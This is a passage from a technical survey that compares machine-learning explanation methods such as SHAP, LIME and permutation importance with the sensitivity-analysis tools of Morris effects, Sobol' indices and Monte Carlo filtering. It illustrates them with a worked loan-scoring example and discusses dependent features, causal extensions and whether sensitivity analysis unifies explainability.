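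Létoffé and colleagues also define a value function from contrastive explanations, which is 1 if changing the features in S can alter the decision. For the applicant, this is true only of sets that contain both income and savings. The Shapley values are again 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and they prove that this value function always gives the same scores as the one based on sufficiency. If the features are added in one order for the first calculation and in reverse for the second, the feature that completes a guarantee in one is the feature that makes a change possible in the other. This is the closest link between attributions and counterfactuals described so far.

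The new scores discard information that the usual ones keep. A set of features that makes refusal 99% likely has a value of 0, the same as a set with no features. The new scores can also take longer to compute. For certain logical circuits, exact SHAP scores can be computed in a manageable amount of time, but computing the scores based on vₐ is NP-hard. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes several other ways to derive importance scores from abductive explanations, some of them without the Shapley value.

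To make the scores practical, Marques-Silva and colleagues check sufficiency on a sample of inputs. Their tool, nuSHAP, counts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the person on those features gets the same prediction. This is quick, but a set can pass just because the sample contains no counterexample. If nobody else in the sample shares the applicant's exact income, her income will look sufficient even if the model would give different predictions to other people with that income.

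Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and one set of handwritten digits, using the samples SHAP had drawn. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. It averaged 0.84 on a four-feature iris dataset, 0.37 on the Adult data, 0.05 on an 85-feature insurance dataset and 0 on the digits. They conclude that SHAP was misleading in almost all the tests. The low overlap shows that the choice of value function matters on ordinary data, not only in constructed examples. However, it counts as an error by SHAP only if importance means logical relevance, which the comparison assumes.

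In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still call the use of Shapley values in explainable AI a prime example of a provable lack of rigour, and they review logic-based alternatives for scoring features.

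## What is sensitivity analysis, and which of its tools does machine learning use?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how variation in a model's inputs affects its output. Scientists and engineers developed it for models they had written themselves, such as simulations of rivers and aircraft. Other examples in *Sobol’ Indices* (Owen, 2016) include programs that compute the properties of a semiconductor or the likely effects of a campaign against malaria. These programs are black boxes in practice because they are usually available only as code rather than a formula, and a single run can be slow.

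### From potato fields to computer simulations

The field's central idea comes from agriculture. In 1923 the statistician Ronald Fisher and his colleague Winifred Mackenzie studied how potato varieties respond to fertiliser. Owen illustrates their method, the analysis of variance, with invented yields for four varieties and three fertilisers. The average yield is 123.0 kg. The third fertiliser raises the yield by 19.4 kg on average and the third variety lowers it by 17.6 kg, so adding these effects to the average predicts 124.8 kg for the two together. The yield in the table is 111.9 kg, and the difference of 12.9 kg is due to the interaction between fertiliser and variety. Wassily Hoeffding extended this calculation from tables to functions in 1948, and Ilya Sobol' obtained the same decomposition in 1969.

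Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, date the field of sensitivity analysis to the 1970s and 1980s, when computers became powerful enough for researchers to run designed experiments on simulations. Its literature is scattered across hydrology, economics, nuclear safety and other disciplines, so outsiders often overlook it. The European Union requires sensitivity analysis when officials assess policies.

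Sensitivity analysts usually start from one of the five standard questions below. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) lists the first four, and Scholbeck and colleagues describe the last.

- Prioritisation: which inputs matter most?
- Fixing: which inputs could take any value without much effect on the output?
- Exploration: how does the output change as an input changes?
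- Robustness: would the conclusions change if the inputs were distributed differently?
- Regional analysis: which inputs lead to outputs of a certain kind, such as a flood?

In sensitivity analysis, the analyst chooses a measure to fit the question. According to Scholbeck and colleagues, machine learning practitioners often choose the method first, and that choice determines what "importance" means.

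### Local and global analysis

Like an explanation, a sensitivity analysis can be local or global. Taking the gradient at the refused loan applicant's values is a local analysis, while a global analysis varies all the inputs over their whole distribution.

The simplest design changes one factor at a time from a fixed starting point. Starting from the refused applicant, the analyst sees three of the four possible applicants, all refused, and misses the fourth, who scores 7. With ten two-valued features, the design covers only 11 of 1,024 combinations. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, describe the same weakness when the design is applied to image models. Covering one eye or the mouth alone may barely change a model's score for a face, while covering both changes it a great deal.

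### Averaging slopes over many starting points

Max Morris kept the single steps but repeated them from many places. His 1991 method follows random paths through the input space, changing one feature at each step and recording its elementary effect:

EEᵢ(x) = [ f(x with xᵢ raised by Δ) − f(x) ] / Δ

In the loan model, the only possible step is from low to high, so Δ is 2. Raising income adds 10 points for someone with high savings and 2 points for someone with low savings, so its elementary effects are 5 and 1. The elementary effects of savings are 4 and 0.

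| Feature | Elementary effects | Mean | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Savings | 4, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shoe size | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean measures a feature's overall influence. The spread measures how much that influence varies from place to place, either because the feature interacts with others or because its own effect is curved. The method does not distinguish between these causes. Both columns are needed because positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean. If the bank scored people by the joint term 2x₁x₂ alone, the effects of income would be 2 and −2, with a mean of 0.

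A path through d features takes d + 1 runs of the model and gives one effect for each feature. Ten paths through 1,000 features take 10,010 runs, which is few enough for a first screening.

Squaring the slopes before averaging them stops positive and negative effects from cancelling. Derivative-based global sensitivity measures do this with exact slopes:

νᵢ = E[ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² ]

For income, this is the average of 25 and 1, which is 13. For savings, it is the average of 16 and 0, which is 8. Each result equals the square of the Morris mean plus the square of the spread, so it combines those two columns into one.

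### Dividing up the variance

The best-known measures divide the variance of the output among the inputs. For the four loan scores, whose mean is 0, the variance is the average of 49, 1, 9 and 9, which is 17. The parts of the functional decomposition, 3x₁, 2x₂ and 2x₁x₂, have variances of 9, 4 and 4. A Sobol' index is one such part divided by the total. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, gives the two versions that analysts use most:

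Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E( Var[Y | all features except Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

The first-order index Sᵢ is the share of the variance we would expect to remove by learning feature i alone. The total index Tᵢ is the share we would expect to remain if we knew every feature except i. For income, our best guess of the score is 3 if income is high and −3 if it is low, and these guesses have a variance of 9. If we know only savings and shoe size, the remaining variance is 25 for people with high savings and 1 for people with low savings, an average of 13.

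| Measure | Income | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 9/17 | 4/17 | 13/17 |
| Total index | 13/17 | 8/17 | 21/17 |
| Shapley effect | 11/17 | 6/17 | 1 |

A large first-order index marks a feature worth measuring precisely, and a total index near zero marks one that can safely be fixed at any value. A first-order index near zero is not enough to justify fixing a feature, because the feature may still affect the score through interactions. If the score were 2x₁x₂, for example, income and savings would each have a first-order index of 0 but a total index of 1. In a flood model that Owen uses as an example, the total indices for the overflow at a dyke are 0.35 for the river's maximum annual flow and 0.28 for the dyke's height. The total index for the length of the river stretch is less than one millionth, so an engineer need not measure it again.

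The total index here equals the mean squared derivative, 13 for income and 8 for savings, because each feature has only two values. In general, the mean squared derivative times a constant that depends on the distribution gives an upper bound on the total index. Suppose income and savings were spread evenly between −1 and 1. Income's total index, which is its part of the variance including the interaction, would then be about 3.4, and its mean squared derivative about 10.3. The constant for this distribution is 4/π², so the bound would be about 4.2. An analyst can use derivatives alone to rule out a feature when its bound is small enough.

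Sobol' also found a way to estimate the indices without computing the decomposition. The analyst draws two random sets of N inputs, replaces one column of the first set with the same column of the second, and runs the model on both the original and altered sets. Half the average squared difference between the outputs estimates the numerator of the total index. Estimating both indices for all p features takes N(p + 2) runs, or just over a million for 1,000 features and N = 1,000.

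Like pure and full effects, the first-order and total indices do not add up to the whole. In *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Song, Nelson and Staum say this is why Art Owen proposed applying the Shapley value to the variance. The value of a set of features is then the variance they explain together. When features are independent, each feature's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices.

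### Whole distributions and chosen regions

Critics say variance loses too much information because it reduces a distribution to one number. For example, a feature that changes the spread of the scores but not their mean has a first-order index of 0. Moment-independent measures instead compare the whole distribution of the output before and after we learn a feature's value. The more the distribution changes on average, the more the feature matters. Borgonovo and colleagues also combine this idea with the Shapley value.

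In Monte Carlo filtering, the analyst runs the model on many random inputs, sorts the outputs into those inside a region of interest and those outside it, and compares the inputs of the two groups. For the bank, the region could be all scores that get a loan. Everyone in that group has high income and high savings, while only a third of refused applicants have high income and a third have high savings. Shoe size has the same distribution in both groups. Comparing one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. If the bank lent to people whose income and savings were both high or both low, half of each group would have high income and half would have high savings, so neither feature would differ between the groups.

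Engineers who study failures often replace the output with a yes-or-no variable for failure and compute its Sobol' indices. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, call these target indices. With refusal as the outcome, income and savings each have a first-order index of 1/3, a total index of 2/3 and a Shapley effect of 1/2, so they matter equally, as they did in the explanation of the applicant's refusal. Aircraft and satellite failures are much rarer than loan refusals. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure probability to within 10% takes about 100 million runs with plain random sampling. Monteiro and colleagues therefore estimate the Shapley effects from a single sample of failing cases.

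### Ideas that both fields invented

Nearly all of these tools have a counterpart in machine learning, often under another name.

| Sensitivity analysis | Machine learning | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | occlusion | both change single features from one starting point |
| Morris effects | Shapley values from sampled orders | both change features one by one along random paths |
| Mean squared derivative | gradient, SmoothGrad | same slopes, but squared and averaged over the population |
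| First-order index | partial dependence plot | the index is the variance of the plotted curve, divided by the output's variance |
| Total index | permutation importance | the importance is twice the index times the variance |
| Shapley effect | SAGE | the same values before division by the variance |
| Monte Carlo filtering | counterfactual search | both start from a desired output, for a population or for one person |

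The rows on indices and Shapley effects apply when the features are independent, the loss is squared error and the model predicts the outcome as well as possible. The loan model meets these conditions. Its permutation importances, 26 and 16, are twice 13 and 8 because Breiman's shuffling swaps columns as Sobol' did but doesn't halve the result. Its SAGE values, 11 and 6, are the Shapley effects multiplied by 17.

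According to Scholbeck and colleagues, machine learning researchers reinvented the low-dimensional terms of Hoeffding's decomposition in 2001 as the partial dependence plot, and many people who use functional ANOVA today do not know of its roots in sensitivity analysis. Scholbeck and colleagues find the same pattern in ablation analysis, which changes a training algorithm's settings one by one and closely resembles one-factor-at-a-time designs.

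Statisticians had reached the Shapley value even earlier. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) traces it to LMG, a regression measure from 1980 that averages how much adding a variable improves the fit, over all orders of adding the variables. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions in 2010, Owen applied it to variance in 2014, and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. Borgonovo and colleagues show how Owen's method and SHAP are related. If v(S) is the amount by which knowing the features in S changes the expected score of one person, then the average of v(S)² over the population is Owen's value function. For income alone, v is 3 or −3, so the average of its square is 9.

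The squaring has to come before the Shapley formula is applied. An analyst who computes SHAP values for all four loan applicants and then averages their squares gets 10 for income and 5 for savings, instead of 11 and 6. The 10 and 5 add up to 15, which is 2 less than the variance of 17.

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, explain why sensitivity analysis and machine learning had so little contact. Until recently, sensitivity analysts concentrated on independent inputs. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a designed experiment on a simulation, but seldom for the data used to train a model. The separation has caused practical problems. Bénard and colleagues found that popular random-forest packages use three definitions of permutation importance, which people treat as interchangeable even though each approaches a different quantity as the data grow.

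### Sobol' indices for images and text

Fel and colleagues applied Sobol' indices to image classifiers. Their method divides a picture into an 11 × 11 grid, fades each cell towards a baseline by a random amount, and records the classifier's output. It repeats this for many random masks and computes each cell's total index. Because the inputs are all altered copies of one picture, this global analysis tool gives a local explanation.

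Suppose we multiply the loan applicant's income and savings by independent random numbers between 0 and 1, which moves each towards the average. The total indices of the resulting scores are 13/16 for income and 1/4 for savings. Occlusion, which never varies both at once, assigned zero to her savings. But an index has no sign, so it does not show that her low savings counted against her. Fel and colleagues propose a variant that takes the sign from occlusion.

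The Sobol' method was tested by greying out the most important pixels first and measuring how fast the classifier's score fell, so lower numbers are better. On 2,000 pictures and a standard network, ResNet50V2, the Sobol' total index scored 0.121, Integrated Gradients 0.123 and RISE 0.127. The differences are small, but the Sobol' method needed 3,936 runs of the network and RISE needed 8,000. Occlusion scored 0.350, worse than the 0.235 for deleting pixels at random. Because it did worse than chance, occlusion may have been set up badly, so this result is weak evidence against it.

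On film reviews with the language model BERT, occlusion did best, scoring 0.531 (lower is better) against 0.662 for the total index and 0.598 for the signed variant. Fel and colleagues attribute the two indices' worse scores to their masks, which removed half the words on average, often including the words that decided the review's rating. When they removed far fewer words, the score improved to 0.527. The choice of perturbation mattered more here than the choice between an index and a simple difference.

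These figures are from 2021, and the lead author, Fel, later questioned the value of such maps. His doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that attribution methods helped real users find biases in simple settings but did little for their understanding in complex ones. One of his explanations is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influence a network's output, but not what the network detects there. He turned to methods that extract concepts from a network and then estimate how important each concept is. Estimating their importance is again an attribution problem, with concepts in place of pixels.

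### Genes, body heat and health surveys

Tools that need less computation suit models with thousands of inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues report that in 2022 van Stein and colleagues compared sensitivity methods under different conditions and used Morris effects to explain a model that makes predictions from genomic data. Others have used Morris effects to rank the inputs of a crop model and to find which training settings affect a model's accuracy. Sensitivity analysts often combine the tools, using Morris effects or derivatives to screen out unimportant inputs before computing Sobol' indices for the rest.

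Another way to save runs is to use an emulator, a fast model that imitates a slow one. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends Sobol' indices when the analyst can run the original model enough times to build an accurate emulator, and its example uses 1,000 runs of a model of material strength. Engineers also call emulators surrogate models, so they can be confused with LIME's surrogates. An emulator has to be fast and accurate, but it may be as hard to understand as the original.

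Polynomial chaos is a popular emulator because the indices can be computed directly from its weights. It represents the output as a weighted sum of uncorrelated polynomials, each with a variance of 1, so the variance of the output is the sum of the squared weights. The loan formula already has this form, with weights 3, 2 and 2 and squares 9, 4 and 4. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) applies polynomial chaos to classifiers whose input images undergo random changes, and *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026) uses it to interpret models that predict how warm or cold people feel.

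Vannucci's method is for analysts who have only a dataset and no simulation to run. It trains a machine learning model on part of the data and uses the rest to estimate first-order indices:

1. It picks a range of values for one feature.
2. For each value, it gives that value to everyone in the data and averages the model's predictions.
3. It divides the variance of these averages by the variance of the ordinary predictions.

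For income in the loan model, the averages are −3 and 3, and the result is 9/17. Vannucci proves that the estimate converges to the right answer as the data grow if the model also converges to the right answer and the features are independent. Independence is a strong assumption for observational data such as NHANES, the American health survey she uses to illustrate the method. She adds a second index that measures, over many subsets of the other features, how much a model's accuracy depends on having a feature available.

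Sensitivity analysis now also uses methods from machine learning. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of explanation methods on engineers' emulators, and warns that these methods often work poorly when inputs are strongly correlated. Mohammadi and colleagues have a second version of their fast Shapley algorithm that divides the variance among the inputs, instead of dividing a single prediction.

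### When features depend on one another

The variances of 9, 4 and 4 add up to 17 only because income and savings are independent. When features are dependent, the decomposition is no longer unique, and the sum includes covariances between its parts. Owen and Prieur point out that some generalised indices can then be negative, so a feature the model ignores, whose index is 0, can rank above one it uses. The column swap can also fail. If only the combinations (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) exist, the second feature can't change while the first is 1.

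The copied shoe size shows how badly the ordinary indices can mislead. If shoe size always matches income in the bank's population, the definitions give these values:

| Measure | Income | Savings | Shoe size | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| Total index | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Shapley effect | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 1 |

Income and shoe size carry the same information. The first-order indices count it twice, and the total indices leave it out because either feature can replace the other. Income's total index is now smaller than its first-order index, which is impossible with independent features. An analyst who dropped every feature with a total index of 0 would drop both and lose 13 of the 17 points of variance.

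Shapley effects avoid these problems. They are never negative, they add up to 1, and they are defined even when some combinations of inputs never occur. But savings now rank first, which should worry the bank because the formula and the applicants' scores haven't changed. Income fell behind only because Shapley effects give part of its credit to a column that the formula does not use.

Owen and Prieur consider it reasonable to give two identical features equal credit, because the output is as much a function of one as of the other. This argument is harder to accept when features are only partly correlated, as in the earlier example from Il Idrissi and colleagues, where an unused feature was credited with about 20% of the variance.

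Herin and colleagues cite the nickname "Shapley's joke" for this behaviour. It makes Shapley effects unreliable for finding features that can be held constant, because an irrelevant feature can have a large Shapley effect. They propose proportional marginal effects instead, which gave the unused feature zero in that example. The weights depend on how much explanatory power the model loses without each feature. The method still can't distinguish exact copies, because leaving out either one loses no explanatory power.

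Monteiro and colleagues also note that a Shapley effect combines what a feature contributes through interactions and through dependence into a single number, which can't show how much comes from each. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) therefore compares Shapley effects with four indices per feature: a first-order and a total index that include the effects of dependence, and another pair that exclude them. Computing time is also a problem. According to Monteiro and colleagues, earlier estimation methods for failures can handle at most about ten inputs.

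Permutation importance also has difficulty with dependent features. Bénard and colleagues prove that it approaches a sum of three terms as the amount of data grows. Two are related to Sobol' indices, but the third grows with the dependence between features and can distort the ranking. Their replacement, Sobol-MDA, estimates how much accuracy a random forest would lose if it were retrained without a feature. It does this without retraining the forest.

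They recommend choosing a measure by its purpose. Someone who wants an accurate model with few inputs should use the total index and drop features one at a time, recalculating the index after each removal. With the copied shoe size, the bank would drop either income or shoe size, and the remaining feature would then have a total index of 13/17. Someone who wants to rank every influential feature for discussion with experts should use Shapley effects, since two correlated features may be different physical quantities that both deserve attention.

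## Does sensitivity analysis unify the explanation methods?

Many tools of sensitivity analysis have counterparts in machine learning, so some researchers regard explanation as a branch of that older field. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* that interpretable machine learning can be seen as sensitivity analysis applied to machine learning. They use the term "interpretable machine learning" to include any effort to understand machine learning, even the study of how training settings affect accuracy. Guidotti and colleagues' survey lists sensitivity analysis as one of several approaches, a distinction that Scholbeck and colleagues want to abandon.

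They revised the position paper in 2024, and the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where they worked, still lists it as a preprint. Later authors tend to cite the claim without disputing it. For example, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) restate it in their review of related work in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*.

### Machine learning as a system

Sensitivity analysts often study systems, in which the output of one model becomes the input of another. An earth system model, for instance, links models of the atmosphere, the ocean, the land and sea ice. Scholbeck and colleagues describe machine learning in the same way:

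| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Tuner τ | data, a learner, the possible training settings, measures of error | the chosen settings λ |
| Learner I | training data and the settings λ | a model f |
| Model f | a person's features | a prediction |
| Explainer Γ | the model f, explanation settings η, data for querying the model | an explanation Ξ |

They add a function c, which gives the model's estimated error on new data for any settings λ. The explanation Ξ can be a single number such as a permutation importance, a set of Shapley values, a changed input, or the predictions of a surrogate model. A change anywhere in the system affects everything after it. For example, different training settings produce a different model, which may have a different explanation even for the same applicant.

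One natural use of the system is to study how an explanation depends on its own settings η, such as the width σ of LIME's weighting function. Suppose LIME fits a line to all four loan applicants, without a complexity penalty, and weights each applicant by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the refused applicant.

| Width σ | Slope for income | Slope for savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
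| 2 | 2.08 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

The slope for savings is almost zero at the smallest width and 1.75 at the largest, so reporting a single value without the width would be misleading. But the slope for income is higher by 1 at every width, so the ranking of the two features stays the same. Scholbeck and colleagues cite earlier work by Bansal and colleagues that examined image explanations in this way.

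Sensitivity analysis also borrows from machine learning. Any explanation method that needs only a model's predictions can explain a physical simulation. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) takes its main tool, the individual conditional expectation, from machine learning. This is a curve that shows how the output for one case changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed.

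Scholbeck and colleagues do not claim to include every interpretation. They leave out unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns such as clusters in unlabelled data, although a few researchers have explained clusters with similar tools. They also concede that a predictive model alone can't show what causes the real outcome. Even if the bank's score predicted repayment perfectly, that wouldn't show that a higher income makes people repay.

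The formal system doesn't prove the unification claim. It represents an explainer as a function that takes a model, settings and data and returns an explanation, and almost any procedure fits that description. The claim depends on such a function always showing how features influence predictions, which Scholbeck and colleagues support with examples instead of a theorem.

### From one change to a whole population

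Borgonovo and colleagues prove a narrower claim about Shapley values. They arrange value functions in a hierarchy, from those that compare two inputs to those that measure variance across a whole population. Here x is the person whose prediction we explain, x⁰ is a starting point, S is a set of features and M is the set of remaining features.

| Value function | v(S) | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Finite change | f(x_S, x⁰_M) − f(x⁰) | local |
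| All-baseline | the mean of the finite-change value over all starting points x⁰ | between local and global |
| Cohort | E[ f(X) given X_S = x_S ] − E[ f(X) ] | between local and global |
| Squared cohort | the square of the cohort value | between local and global |
| Variance | the mean of the squared cohort value over all people x | global |

The first three are the familiar fixed-baseline, marginal and conditional ways of removing features, apart from a constant. Borgonovo and colleagues call the middle levels "glocal" because each concerns one person but uses the whole population as the reference.

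At the local level, they split the change in the output into parts:

φᵢ = f(x⁰ with feature i changed) − f(x⁰)

φᵢⱼ = f(x⁰ with features i and j changed) − f(x⁰) − φᵢ − φⱼ

Larger groups of features get terms in the same way, and all the terms add up to f(x) − f(x⁰).

We can use the loan model to get from this level to the next. The refused applicant has a score of −3, and the table splits the change in score from each of the four possible applicants to this one.

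| Starting point | Income alone | Savings alone | Interaction | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high income, high savings | −10 | −8 | +8 | −10 |
| high income, low savings | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| low income, high savings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| low income, low savings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −3 | −2 | +2 | −3 |

The last row is the functional decomposition of her score. A comparison with the whole population is therefore an average of comparisons with individual people, and one successful applicant accounts for most of the result.

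Another theorem connects finite changes with gradients. Suppose the refused applicant raises both her income and her savings by Δ. The Shapley values of the resulting change, divided by Δ, are 1 + Δ for income and Δ for savings. As Δ shrinks to zero, they approach 1 and 0, which is the gradient at her values. If an analyst repeats this for small changes from many starting points, the averages of the squared results approximate the derivative-based measures that engineers use for screening.

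Linking SHAP to variance requires weighting interactions differently. Income appears in two parts of the loan model, 3x₁ and 2x₁x₂, with variances of 9 and 4. SHAP halves the interaction, which divides its variance by four, so the variance of income's SHAP values is 9 + 1 = 10. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the variance equals the Shapley effect if the interaction is instead divided by the square root of the number of features in it, here √2. This gives the correct value, 9 + 2 = 11, and explains why squaring and averaging SHAP values gives too little. The formula requires independent features, but averaging the squared cohort values, the last step in the table of value functions, does not.

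One of their links equates DeepLIFT's contribution scores with finite-change Shapley values, which is not true in general. The two small networks that compute the same function are a counterexample, because they have the same Shapley values, 1.5 and −0.5, but different DeepLIFT scores.

Borgonovo and colleagues applied the hierarchy to a neural network that predicts medical insurance premiums from ten features, using data on 986 people. Age had the largest Shapley effect across the whole population, but among people aged 30 to 40, having had a transplant mattered most. Compared with the average policyholder, being over 50 and having had several operations raised the premium by more than the sum of their separate effects. But in the analysis of variance, the interaction between age and number of surgeries was strongly negative, which means they carry overlapping information about premiums.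 A policyholder who wants to understand her bill needs the comparison with the average policyholder, while a company deciding which data to collect needs the analysis of variance. The theorems connect the levels of the hierarchy, but a result at one level can't replace a result at another, and Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that there is no universal strategy for analysing a model.

### Can sensitivity analysis handle counterfactuals?

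A unified account also has to include explanations that don't give scores. The refused applicant's counterfactual has high income and high savings, which would raise her score from −3 to 7. The finite-change terms split this ten-point gain as follows:

| | Income | Savings | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing it alone | 2 | 0 | |
| Interaction | | | 8 |
| Shapley share | 6 | 4 | |
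| Effect including the whole interaction | 10 | 8 | |

The interaction is the most useful number for her because it shows that eight of the ten points depend on making both changes. The Shapley shares don't show this, so she might think that higher savings alone would bring four points, when they would bring none.

Lu and Borgonovo (2025), in *Combining Counterfactuals and Sensitivity Analysis*, propose this kind of analysis for people refused a loan or a university place. They criticise the common practice of scoring a feature by how often it changes across a set of counterfactuals, because a feature may change often but have little effect. A count also doesn't show the direction of the effect or the feature's interactions with other features.

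Lu and Borgonovo's algorithm also looks for impossible points between the person and the counterfactual. If shoe size always rose with income, changing the applicant's income first would create someone with high income and small shoes, who does not exist in the population. They applied the method to a synthetic example and several real datasets, but their conference abstract gives no figures.

The analysis is more informative if the output is the decision, with 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Changing income alone or savings alone then has an effect of 0, and their interaction is 1. In general, if every feature has only two values, we can compare a person with someone who differs in every feature. The smallest sets of features with a nonzero term are then exactly the contrastive explanations, which are the smallest sets whose change can alter the decision. Changing only part of such a set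 has no effect, so the set's own term must equal the whole change in the decision. With more than two values per feature, the result applies only to the particular changed input in the comparison.

The analysis so far assumes that someone has already found a counterfactual. Finding one means working backwards from a desired output to an input, and a single local sensitivity analysis can miss the answer. At the applicant's values, the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for savings, so saving more appears not to help her. If she raises her income first, the gradient for savings grows, reaching 4 when her income is high. A search that follows the gradient therefore has to repeat the analysis at every step.

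The traditional tool closest to counterfactual explanations is Monte Carlo filtering, which also starts from a desired output. Scholbeck and colleagues describe it and include counterfactual explanations in their system, but they do not connect the two. Filtering describes a population, but an analyst could use it to find one loan applicant's counterfactual by keeping the random inputs that lead to a loan and choosing the one nearest to the applicant. That requires a distance measure, and sensitivity analysis has no standard way to choose one.

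### A causal extension with a similar name

In *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, Gao and Zhao (2024) measure how much of the variation in an outcome comes from each variable, taking into account how the variables cause one another. Their use of "counterfactual" differs from its use in methods that search for a changed input that gets a better decision.

Their idea comes from twin studies. Imagine that everyone has a twin with the same environment but newly drawn genes. The more the twins differ in height, the more height depends on genes. For an outcome Y that depends on genes G and environment E, the measure is

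ξ = Var( Y(G, E) − Y(G′, E) ) / ( 2 Var(Y) )

where G′ is the independent second draw. In the loan model, we can give every applicant a twin with the same savings and a newly drawn income. The average squared difference between their scores is 26, and the variance of the scores is 17, so ξ is 26/34, or 13/17. This is income's total Sobol' index. Gao and Zhao prove that, for independent variables, the total index is the only measure that satisfies their axioms, apart from a constant factor. It therefore has a uniqueness theorem of its own, comparable to Shapley's.

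They extend the measure to dependent variables by separating the part of a variable determined by its causes from the variation it adds itself. They redraw only the added variation for the twin. Suppose the bank's shoe sizes match incomes because income determines shoe size. Shoe size then adds no variation and gets 0, while income gets 13/17. If shoe size determined income instead, shoe size would get 13/17 and income 0, even though the formula uses only income. The ordinary total indices are 0 for both features in either case.

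The causal diagram has to come from outside the data. Gao and Zhao illustrate this with two variables that behave like independent coin tosses, each −1 or 1, and an outcome that is their product. The observed data are the same whether or not one variable affects the other, but the explainabilities can differ. If neither variable affects the other, each has an explainability of 1. If the first helps determine the second, the first can have an explainability of 0 and the second 1. These values can be reversed if the second helps determine the first.

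Even with a diagram, data usually can't determine the measure, because the measure depends on how the same person would respond under two different conditions. Gao and Zhao therefore assume that people keep the same rank under every condition. With this assumption, they found that sex and education explained substantial shares of income inequality, and that these shares varied with age.

Saha and colleagues apply a related idea to neural networks. In their relay-race analogy, if a runner receives the baton late and passes it on even later, his intrinsic contribution to the final delay is only the time he lost himself. For independent features, one version of their measure equals the Shapley effect, which in the loan model is 11/17 for income and 6/17 for savings. In a test that set features rated unimportant to zero and measured the change in the output, their method did 6% to 7% better than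 the best alternative on two real datasets and tied with most others on a synthetic one.

Both extensions handle dependent features better than the classical indices do, and they address part of the concession about causality. But they explain variation across a population, so the refused applicant still wouldn't learn from them what to change.

### Is the definition too broad?

If sensitivity analysis is any study of how inputs influence outputs, it is hard to name an explanation of a prediction that doesn't count. Scholbeck and colleagues even include the coefficients of a linear regression and the splits of a decision tree, which people can read without changing any input. A definition this broad cannot settle disagreements between methods, because crediting the applicant's savings with −2, −1 or 0 would count equally as sensitivity analysis.

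Defenders can reply that a shared vocabulary is useful even when it excludes little, because it helps researchers find earlier work. Researchers would have saved effort, for example, if they had known that Hoeffding's decomposition already contained the partial dependence plot. This is a good reason for researchers in the two fields to read each other's work, but it doesn't show that the definition has explanatory power.

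Some engineers prefer to keep explainable AI and sensitivity analysis separate. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) argues that explainable AI complements global sensitivity analysis rather than replacing it, because Sobol' indices give little information about individual cases or the direction of an effect. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since the paper contrasts explanations with global analysis, whereas Scholbeck and colleagues also count local analysis as sensitivity analysis, and local analysis does give directions for individual cases.

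### Does sensitivity explain a prediction or only a change?

Samek and Müller object that sensitivity analysis explains the change in a prediction instead of the prediction itself. They use the term for gradient methods, and the objection is sound for those methods. The applicant's gradient of 1 and 0 shows how a small raise would change her score, but not why her score is −3.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) illustrates the difference with the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂). When both features are 0, a small change in x₁ affects the output and a small change in x₂ does not, so the gradients are 1 and 0. But the sine contributes 0 to the output and the cosine contributes 1, so the attributions are 0 and 1, the opposite ranking. Gradients and attributions also have different units, since a gradient measures output per unit of input and an attribution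 measures output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise finds plain gradients and SmoothGrad unsuitable for measuring a feature's effect on one prediction. In its regression example, both methods gave linear effects a score of about one regardless of the feature's value.

The objection is weaker against the broad claim, because attributions also explain a change, though a larger one. The cosine gets a credit of 1 only when compared with a reference where it is zero, such as its average over a full cycle. If the reference were x₂ = 0, its credit would be zero. Similarly, the applicant's Shapley values explain the three-point difference between her score and the average.

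Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested how far apart the two kinds of explanation are in practice. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The methods formed three groups:

- plain gradients
- gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation, whose reference the method itself determines
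- Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, whose reference the user chooses

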